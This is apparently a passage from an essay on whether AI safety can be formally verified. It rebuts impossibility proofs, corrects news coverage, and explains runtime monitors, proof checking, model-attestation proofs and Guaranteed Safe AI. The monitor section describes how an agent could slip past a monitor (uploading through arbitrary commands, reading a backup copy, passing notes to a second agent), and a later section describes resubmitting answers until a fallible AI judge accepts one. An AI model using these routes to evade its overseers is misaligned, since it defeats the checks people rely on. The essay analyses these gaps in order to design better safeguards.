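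The proof that checking is hard uses *tautologies*, logical formulas that are true for all values of their variables. For any formula, Yao constructs a system that reads one bit for each variable and causes a catastrophe exactly when those bits make the formula false. The system is safe if and only if the formula is a tautology. Deciding whether a formula is a tautology is *coNP-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem where a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "no". Here the evidence is a set of values that makes the formula false. The reduction is valid and shows that some systems are hard to check.

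Yao's proof does not support the claim that a realistic safety limit, such as one failure in a billion, falls in the hard range for any sufficiently complex system. One bad input out of 2^m is a failure rate of 2^−m, so the proof covers only limits below roughly that rate, and this range shrinks as systems become more complex. With m = 100, it includes only limits below about 10⁻³⁰. A limit of one in a billion is far higher, and by the rule of three, about three billion random tests without a failure would support it with 95% confidence, if the tests resemble real use and the tester recognises every failure.

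Yao replies to such objections that a powerful system with the wrong goals will seek out rare cases, so good average behaviour is not reassuring. This is a good reason to want a guarantee that covers the worst-case input, but the hardness result concerns the worst-case *system*, which developers do not have to build.

Yao also writes that verification requires exponential time, which nobody has proved for any coNP-complete problem. Researchers often justified such statements with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that 3SAT has no algorithm faster than exponential. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms that refute it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, describe them as only slightly faster than exponential and consider a weaker hypothesis still plausible. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential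 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), algorithms of Anthropic's type give no speedup on general 3SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. In practice, hard instances therefore take as long to solve as before.

The argument also claims that safe systems are too rare to find. There are 2^(2^m) ways to assign a yes or no to every string of m bits, so if only one is safe, a random choice will almost never find it. But most tasks allow more than one safe solution, and developers don't choose at random. Correct sorting programs are extremely rare among random texts, yet people write them all the time. In Yao's own experiment, 0.372% of 50,000 random policies kept the probability of a hazard to 1% or less, so a random search would find one in about 270 attempts.

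Yao also claims that the robustly safe parameter settings of a ReLU network have zero volume among all possible settings. The three-unit network that returns the larger of two numbers is a counterexample. When both inputs are between 0 and 1, its output never exceeds 1. If the safety limit is 2, the network stays safe when all its weights change slightly, so the safe settings around it have positive volume.

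### Behaviour too complex to certify

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the string can produce it.

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) uses this measure to argue that verification has limits that no amount of computing power can remove. In his set-up, x records a single interaction: an input, the system's output and the policy the output must follow. He concludes that no fixed, sound verifier can certify all policy-compliant interactions above some level of complexity.

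The theorem behind this concerns statements of the form "x complies with the policy and K(x) is greater than n". Suppose a sound proof system could prove such a statement for n = 1,000,000. A program could then search through all proofs until it found one, and print the x it mentions. The search routine would take perhaps 10,000 bits and the number n another 20, so the program would describe x in about 10,020 bits. This contradicts the proof, which established that x has no description of 1,000,000 bits or fewer. So for large enough n, no such proof exists.

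This argument correctly shows that the complexity of x cannot be proved, as Gregory Chaitin established in 1974, but it does not show that x's compliance with the policy cannot be proved. Suppose the policy requires the output to be an even number. Half of all outputs comply, including enormously complex ones, and a checker can certify each of them by looking at its last binary digit. The example satisfies Hasan's assumption that a fixed share of all possible interactions comply, but contradicts his conclusion.

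Hasan recommends that systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. The proposal is sensible, but if his conclusion were true, the proofs it relies on would not exist. In practice, a developer whose policy is a program that always halts can check any single interaction by running that program.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

All the systems discussed so far stay the same after someone checks them. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) considers systems that modify their own code, and asks whether a checker can tell in advance that the next version will still be safe.

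He represents self-modification as an update rule, a program that takes the text of one version and produces the text of the next. What the new version computes may depend only on what the old one computed. Suppose that the update makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never answers counts as unsafe and remains unsafe after the update. Then, by Rice's theorem, no procedure can determine, for every program, whether the update leaves its safety unchanged.

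The theorem does not imply Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that a lasting guarantee is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. In one counterexample, each new version of a program runs the old one and adds 2 to its answer, and a program is safe if it always answers and never returns 7. A program that always returns 5 is safe, but its next version returns 7, so the theorem applies to this update rule. If the first program always returns 0, however, its successors return 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. Every version computes something new, and all of them are safe because their answers are always even.

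Finding such an invariant for a capable AI system would be far harder, and perhaps nobody will, but the theorem does not rule it out. Gumbau Mezquita himself notes that the theorem no longer applies if developers allow only a fixed set of harmless changes. They can also stop the system after each change and check the new version before it runs. The first option limits how much the system can improve, and the second pauses it for every check.

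He also rejects the proposal by Melo and colleagues to use finite systems that halt. He grants that a checker can decide whether one finite system is safe, given enough time, but argues that an AI needs a guarantee for every finite configuration it might ever run on. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can confirm every statement that holds in all finite structures. But this result, too, is about arbitrary statements, so it doesn't rule out a proof that one particular design is safe on machines of every size. Many developers also need a guarantee only for the machines they own.

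Gumbau Mezquita also argues that people cannot leave the checking to a second AI. To check a general system, the supervisor would have to be equally general, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. This is a serious problem if the supervisor must predict the system's behaviour unaided. It does not arise in the same way if the system supplies a proof, because a small proof checker can confirm a proof about a program far larger than itself. He objects that the system could not then take safe actions whose proofs are too long, which is a real drawback.

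### What developers can choose, and what they cannot

Software engineers have a good general answer to these arguments because they can choose to build programs that can be verified. The Linux eBPF verifier, for example, may fail to verify a program, and developers then rewrite their code until it passes. If a developer supplies a proof with the program, the checker only has to check that proof, not find one. Some safe programs are never certified, but for most purposes a different program that can be certified will do.

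Rejecting every system that a verifier cannot prove safe is a less convincing answer for large AI models. Developers train these models and keep the ones that perform best, rather than writing them line by line, and nothing in this process makes a short safety proof likely to exist. If a verifier returned "unknown" for every competitive model, a developer who followed this rule could deploy none of them. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but so far they have done so with small networks, and often with some loss of accuracy. This is a stronger objection than any of the impossibility theorems, but it applies to current methods and model sizes, so better training or better proof search could overcome it.

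The other difficulty is that "harm" has no agreed formal definition. Alfonseca and colleagues assume one, and Melo and colleagues leave the definition to the judge. Yao describes a system that has to avoid every outcome on many people's separate lists of catastrophes. Each list may be reasonable, but together they may forbid every possible output, and adding one person's list can make a system unsafe that was safe before.

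Without an exact definition of harm, nobody can prove either that a system is harmless or that harmlessness is undecidable. Developers can state narrower requirements exactly, for example that an agent never sends customer records outside the company's network. A proof of this would be valuable, but it would not cover most of what people mean by harm.

### "Scientists proved it impossible"

In October 2026 RBC-Ukraine reported that fundamental mathematical limits make it impossible to build AI that is completely predictable and safe. In the headline of its Russian version, *8 квадриллионов лет на проверку* ("8 quadrillion years to check"), the site said that scientists had proved safe AI impossible. A second Ukrainian news site repeated the story, and both attributed it to a study in *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* without giving the study's author or title.

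That journal published Rice's paper in 1953, and the reports describe Rice's theorem and give its date. The "study" is therefore most likely Rice's paper, which is more than 70 years old and is about sets of numbers. The reports must have had another source as well, since they also discuss a quantum algorithm from 1996, but they don't name one.

RBC-Ukraine describes the theorem fairly well, saying that no program can check *arbitrary* code and guarantee that it behaves as its author intended. It then drops the word "arbitrary" and states that nobody can guarantee the safety of AI. It adds that scientists have given up on proving safety and use only limited tests. Yet RBC-Ukraine also covered Anthropic's machine-checked proofs for 123 software libraries.

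The 8 quadrillion years come from a different problem, finding the shortest route through 30 cities by trying every possible order. Such problems can be solved without trying every order. Eurasia Review recounts how researchers proved in 2004 that a route through 24,978 places in Sweden was the shortest possible, using the equivalent of about 85 years on one processor. RBC-Ukraine's example from AI safety has six settings with ten values each, which give a million combinations. A computer checking a billion combinations per second, the speed behind RBC-Ukraine's own route figures, would check them all in a thousandth of a second.

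A November opinion piece, OpEdNews' *Sounding the Alarm on AI Alignment*, makes the same unsupported inference. It correctly claims that no universal safety checker can exist, but then calls Turing's result the basis for "a proof that alignment is impossible". It answers the objection that banks and carmakers manage without such guarantees by saying that a failure of advanced AI could ruin the whole world. That risk is a reason to demand much stronger evidence about a particular AI system before anyone deploys it, but it doesn't affect whether such evidence can exist.

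## Checking actions and outputs when the system itself cannot be verified

Even if nobody can verify a large AI model, people can still limit its actions and check some of its answers. A *runtime monitor* is a program that watches another program's actions and stops it before it breaks a rule. For some tasks, a system can also support its answer with a proof or other evidence that a separate checker can confirm. People still have to trust the monitor or checker, but it can be far smaller than the model.

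### A monitor with two states

Suppose a program may read a secret file and may send messages, but must send nothing after it has read the file. The computer scientist Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, published in 2000, uses this rule as an example. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read the file, so it needs two states:

| State | Program tries to read the file | Program tries to send | Any other action |
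|---|---|---|---|
| file not yet read | allow, and change to "file read" | allow | allow |
| file read | allow | halt the program | allow |

If a program sends a greeting, reads the file, does a calculation and then tries to send the result, the monitor allows the first three actions and halts the program before the last.

No procedure can determine in advance, for every program, whether it will break this rule, since a program might simulate p on x before it reads the file and sends it. The monitor doesn't have to work out whether p halts, because the program reaches the file only if p halts, and the monitor is already in place when the program tries to send.

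The monitor provides a guarantee for every program. It is in the second state whenever the program has read the file, and it blocks all messages in that state. This invariant holds whatever the program does, and proving it requires examining only the monitor. This does not conflict with undecidability, because the guarantee is about each program combined with the monitor, and that combination can't break the rule.

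### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider proved that a monitor that can only watch a program and halt it can enforce only safety properties, those for which any violation shows after finitely many steps. Such a monitor has to evaluate each run separately, using only what has happened so far. If the run so far is unacceptable, the monitor must halt it even if later steps could correct the problem, because the program might stop before those steps happen. It also has to reject any bad run within a finite time.

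A monitor of this kind therefore can't make a program do anything useful. Schneider describes a monitor that, once a customer has paid, stops an online seller's program from doing anything except deliver the service. The program can still comply by stopping altogether, in which case the customer gets nothing.

Secrecy is difficult for a different reason. A program could leak a secret bit by sending a greeting if the bit is 1 and staying silent if it is 0. The greeting looks harmless in any single run, and the leak is visible only when someone compares runs with different secrets. A monitor can prevent the leak with a stricter rule, such as forbidding the program to send anything after it reads the secret, but this also blocks messages that reveal nothing about the secret.

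Some safety properties can't be enforced either. A monitor can't enforce "no user waits more than ten seconds", because time keeps passing after it halts the program. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's theory to deal with such cases by distinguishing the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

More powerful monitors can hold back a program's actions or insert their own, and they can enforce some requirements that are not safety properties. For example, a monitor could hold back each payment until the seller delivers and then release it.

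### What the monitor has to see and control

The guarantee holds only if the monitor can observe every action the rule covers and stop a forbidden one before it takes effect. The monitored program must also be unable to change the monitor, and someone must state the rule in terms of actions the monitor can recognise.

The last condition is harder to meet than the two-state table suggests. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them deeply hidden, and that the definition of "send" has to include them all. An AI agent's harness, the program that carries out the model's requests, is a convenient place for a monitor. But if the harness lets the agent run arbitrary commands, a monitor that looks only for requests to send email will miss a program the agent writes to upload the file to a website. Blocking the machine's network connection would stop both the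 email and the upload.

"Read" has to be defined just as carefully, since the agent might open a backup copy of the file. If there are two agents, the first could read the file and leave a note for the second, which the rule still allows to send messages because it has never opened the file. Monitoring each agent separately would show no violation. To prevent this, the monitor has to treat the two agents as one program, or count reading the first agent's notes as reading the file.

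Timing matters because some actions can't be undone. A monitor that examines a log every hour may be good enough for changes to a document with saved versions, but someone may have already used a leaked password by the time the monitor finds it. Some rules also can't be expressed as lists of forbidden actions. A monitor can block every message to an address outside a company, but whether a message breaks the rule "never mislead a customer" depends on what the message means and what the customer already believes.

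Monitoring every machine instruction would be slow. Schneider notes that checking a program adds much less overhead where the operating system already intervenes, for instance when the program opens a file. Another method is to insert the monitor's checks into the program before it runs, although the tool that inserts them becomes part of the trusted base. A program needs no monitor for a given rule if it comes with a proof that it will never break that rule, which is called *proof-carrying code*.

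### Checking the Riemann proof

The same division of labour made it possible to check the 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge and Claude, even though nobody had verified Claude or read the whole proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge said he was releasing the proof before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

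The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day after its release. Their joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints, lists four checks:

1. **The statement is right.** Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
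3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

The third check guards against theorems that don't mean what they appear to mean. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that anyone can define a complicated statement that isn't the Riemann hypothesis, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it. An author can also redefine the whole numbers in Lean, which gives a familiar-looking theorem a different meaning.

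An author can also add axioms in Lean, so someone could "prove" a conclusion in one line by adding it as an axiom. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separate build on an isolated machine also reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the exported proof exactly.

The checkers worked on this export because Lean source files can run code during compilation, and malicious code might interfere with the check. The export only records the proof and runs no code. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, also come with formal proofs, based on the axioms of set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

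Tests also provide evidence about the checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena runs them on valid and invalid proofs and ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept. Rejecting a valid proof counts for less, which is sensible because users rely on a checker's acceptance.

Even if Claude had wanted to deceive everyone, it would have had to get a false proof past all of these checks, so whether the theorem was proved did not depend on its honesty or general reliability. None of these checks would apply to the same model's unsupported opinion about another conjecture.

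The certificate also covers only the formal text. In September 2026, OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof for its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but someone reading the paper would be studying a different argument from the one the checker accepted. Checking established that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but the mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, as IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

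### Checkers that can be wrong

This method works because the proof checkers are sound. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) illustrates how little the search method affects correctness when the checker is exact. Two search programs repaired small logical programs with eight true-or-false inputs, and the checker tested each proposed repair on all 256 input combinations. One search tried the candidates in order, while the other used the checker's counterexamples to skip candidates that could not be right. The first needed 1,094 calls to the checker on average and the second about ten. Both eventually found a correct repair for all 2,187 tasks, and neither could get a wrong one accepted.

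Most answers from a language model, such as a medical summary or a business plan, have no exact checker. Developers often use a second language model as a judge, and may run it several times and take the majority verdict. If each run has at least a two-thirds chance of judging the given answer correctly, and the runs are independent, Lu's bound for 101 runs puts the chance of a wrong majority at about 0.4% or less. But if a persuasive phrase makes the judge wrong most of the time, more runs make a wrong majority more likely. Lu therefore requires evidence other than agreement between runs that a learned judge is reliable on the task.

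An imperfect judge is more likely to accept a bad answer if a system can keep submitting answers until one passes. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, independently each time. If a system submits 500 different bad answers, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. A sound proof checker doesn't have this weakness, because it never accepts an invalid proof, no matter how many are submitted.

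### Proving which model replied

A reply can also come with a cryptographic proof of which model produced it, though the proof doesn't show that the reply is right. FlashProve, Anthropic's November 2026 prototype for this, works in two steps. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights. It then attaches a proof to each reply. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the reply can check the proof without seeing the weights.

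Anthropic tested this on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security reports that the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. Producing the proof takes roughly 70 to 95 times the GPU time that standard software needs to process the same text. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) adds that the prototype handles no more than 1,024 tokens of context. The prototype also proves the output of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and never picks tokens at random, so an ordinary service running the same model might give a different reply.

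*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proving the calculation as the service actually runs it, by checking random samples instead of every step. If at least half of the computation in a category is wrong, the probability that 105 random samples all miss the fault is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. This guarantee is weaker than one from checking every step, because with the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would require 691 samples per category. Song also explicitly excludes from the guarantee whether anything that external tools return to the model is true.

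Another system, *Sable* (2026), proves a model's exact computation, but each proof reveals some information about the model. About 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. Some processors can instead certify what software they are running, an approach that *AViD Workshop 2026* calls confidential computing. Song objects that users must then trust the chip maker's keys and firmware.

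None of these systems shows whether a reply is good. If the committed model recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the proof that it did so is still valid. Such proofs can, however, connect a reply to other evidence about the model. When an independent evaluator has tested one version, a proof can show customers that the provider is serving that version and has not replaced it with a cheaper one. The test results then apply to the model customers are using, although the proof does not make the tests themselves more reliable.

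### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers also want guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out this approach, which has three parts: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification; and a *verifier*, which shows that the system meets the specification in that world model. The result may be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

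Checking a specification requires a world model whenever the specification mentions something outside the computer. "The program never turns the heater on above 90 degrees" concerns only the program and its sensor reading, but checking "The tank never gets hotter than 95 degrees" also requires a model of how the heater affects the tank.

Suppose a neural network that nobody can verify controls the heater. A monitor reads the temperature once a minute and, if the reading is above 90 degrees, locks the heater off until the next reading. In the world model, the tank warms by at most 3 degrees a minute with the heater on and never warms with it off, and the sensor is accurate to within 1 degree. If the reading is 90 or less, the true temperature is at most 91, so it is at most 94 a minute later. If the reading is higher, the tank doesn't warm. A tank that starts at 94 degrees or below therefore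 never gets hotter than 94, whatever the network does.

Andrew Dickson's August 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* raises several objections to such proposals. One is that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world. The proof about the tank is correct, but a fire in the next room could still overheat the tank. Dickson also argues that the most serious threats from AI involve systems far too complex to model, such as living things and societies, and that nobody could measure their starting state precisely enough.

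*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* had already answered part of this. A world model need not be complete, and the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will be used. Where the exact behaviour is uncertain, the model can allow for a wider range of behaviour than will actually occur. The tank example does this with an upper limit on the rate of warming and a margin for sensor error, so nobody has to calculate the flow of heat or know the exact starting temperature.

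This answer works well for the tank, because the cautious limits still leave the heater useful. It is much less convincing for a system that advises millions of people. A model that allowed for every way they might react would rule out almost any message, while a narrower model might omit the reaction that causes the damage. Dickson's objection about complexity therefore seems right for general-purpose AI, at least with current modelling methods.

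Doubt about the world model also limits how strong the final safety claim can be. Suppose a proof shows that the probability of a disaster is at most one in a billion if the model is right, and engineers are 99% sure that it is. If the model is wrong, disaster could be certain, so they can only conclude that the overall probability is at most about 1%. They can lower this bound with better evidence for the model, but not with a better proof.

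Dickson also doubted that advances in AI would make this kind of verification much easier before it was too late. Since then, AI has made the verifier's part of the work far easier, as the proofs about 123 software libraries and the xv6 kernel show. The xv6 proof included a small world model covering the processor, the disk and sudden power failures. But engineers designed those components to follow written rules, and nobody has comparable rules for a human body or an economy. In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency started a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop tools for the whole approach.

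The specification remains a problem even with a perfect world model. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) argues that any formal specification of an ambiguous idea such as "harm" must be incomplete, and proposes safety limits that physical devices enforce whatever the software does. A pressure-relief valve, for example, opens at a set pressure even if the controller has failed or been taken over by an attacker, so engineers can test the valve without examining the network.
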